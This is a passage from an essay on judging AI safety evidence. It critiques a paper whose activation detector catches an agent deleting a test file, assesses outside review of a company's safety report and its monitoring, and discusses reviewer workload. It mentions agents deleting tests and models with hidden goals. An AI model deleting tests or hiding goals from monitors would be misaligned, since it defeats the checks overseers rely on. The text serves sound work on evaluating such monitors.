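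The authors rightly state how many versions they tried, but they chose among them using the same 100 runs, so the paper has no final test on unused runs. If all 20 versions had a true AUC of 0.86 and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the best one would score about 0.89 by luck. Selection could therefore explain about 0.03 of the 0.05 lead.

The comparison is also unequal because the detector uses activations from the whole run, while the baseline gets only the final message. A text monitor given the whole run might detect the deletion of the file. The paper also tests 20 versions of the detector but only one wording of the monitor's instructions. It leaves out two simple alternatives, which are running a logistic regression on the same activations and asking the agent whether it deleted a test, then comparing its probabilities for "yes" and "no". In tests on models with hidden goals,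 the second method did as well as a complex probe.

Even without these problems, the lead could be due to chance. If the two scores correlate at 0.5 across evaluation sets, the paired 95% interval for the lead runs from −0.02 to 0.12. Each version was trained with a single seed, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The recommendation has the least support. The paper does not test another agent or project. Its 50 harmless runs are also too few to show whether the false-alarm rate is as low as 1%, because a single false alarm would already make the measured rate 2%.

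A reviewer does not have to reject this paper outright. An AUC of 0.91 is too far above 0.5 for luck or selection to plausibly explain it, so the activations probably contain information about deletions. A revised paper could make only that claim if it included a control with random labels, a simple baseline and a final test on new runs.

To claim that their detector is better than the text monitor, the researchers would have to give the monitor the whole run and the same amount of tuning, then repeat the comparison with several seeds. Judging by Emir and colleagues' figures, they would need roughly 150 to 450 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.05. To recommend the detector, they would need to test it on several agents and projects and on far more harmless runs. For example, if it raised 30 false alarms in 3,000 independent harmless runs, its true false-alarm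 rate would probably be between 0.7% and 1.4%. Harmless runs are fairly easy to collect, because most agents produce them all day.

### Outside review of a company's claim

AI companies also make safety claims in their own reports, which do not go through a journal. Suppose a company reports that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm, and an outside group reviews the report. The group agrees, but finds that the risk is low mainly because the models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that the company's safeguards contribute little.

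A reviewer who checked only the conclusion would have approved the report. The reasons matter because the risk may rise with the next, more capable model, even with the same safeguards. To credit the safeguards, the company would need a comparison with equally capable models that lack them.

The group might also need to see failures and transcripts that the company left out of the public version, since these could show that the company's monitoring is weaker than the published evidence suggests. Some reviewers may therefore need confidential access to assess claims about real use. But in such a review the group judges a company's whole case for safety, not a comparison between two methods, so it is only a partial model for reviewing papers.

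### Cost, box-ticking and overworked reviewers

Researchers outside the large companies may struggle to meet some of these demands, but the three that apply to every paper take little work. Authors can count variants by keeping a log, set aside some data for a final test, and often have a language model write a reasonable baseline in half an hour. Running several random seeds takes little compute for probes, which train quickly, but a lot for methods that retrain a whole model. Good evaluation data can also be hard to produce, particularly for deception, where researchers struggle to establish the right labels. The grading spares early work most of these burdens, so a small team can publish an idea with modest evidence and leave the large comparison to others, much as Boulesteix and colleagues suggest.

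Another objection is that authors will tick boxes without improving their research. Medical reviewers have met versions of this problem. *Artificial Intelligence in bone Metastases* notes that nobody has established how much each TRIPOD item should count or what score is acceptable. In *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, the reviewers kept the older version of PROBAST because they expected the newer one to detect mostly missing information in older studies rather than actual bias. In AI safety, the checklist in the LPS-Bench paper showed that confidence intervals were missing, but the authors did not add any.

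Reviewers can make box-ticking harder by asking for results instead of assurances. A researcher can easily answer yes to "Did you use an appropriate baseline?", but has to run a logistic regression on the same inputs to report its AUC. Reviewers also need room for judgement. Moons and colleagues do not automatically rate a study poorly for one bad answer, and a safety paper should not fail because one demand makes no sense for its method.

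The most serious objection to these requirements is that reviewers have no time to enforce them. Ellington and colleagues report that submissions to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, rose from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026. Submissions to NeurIPS more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, to 21,575. Authors often serve as reviewers, so the number of reviewers can grow with submissions, but the new reviewers may have less experience.

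The pressure extends beyond conferences. Ellington and colleagues also report that the publisher Springer Nature received 3.1 million submissions in 2025, over 30% more than the year before. Submissions to the preprint server arXiv rose 36% between 2023 and 2025, to 284,486.

Long checklists would make this worse, so the work has to shift from reviewers to authors and software. Authors could answer the eight demands in a one-page table, with a number or a link to a file for each. A conference could return papers with an incomplete table before any reviewer reads them. Programs could build simple baselines and recalculate confidence intervals from the published per-example scores. Ellington and colleagues cite a randomised study at ICLR 2025 in which automated feedback led to more informative reviews, which is some evidence that software can help. Reviewers could then focus on questions that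 are harder to automate, such as whether an expert would have chosen a different baseline and whether the paper claims more than its tests support.
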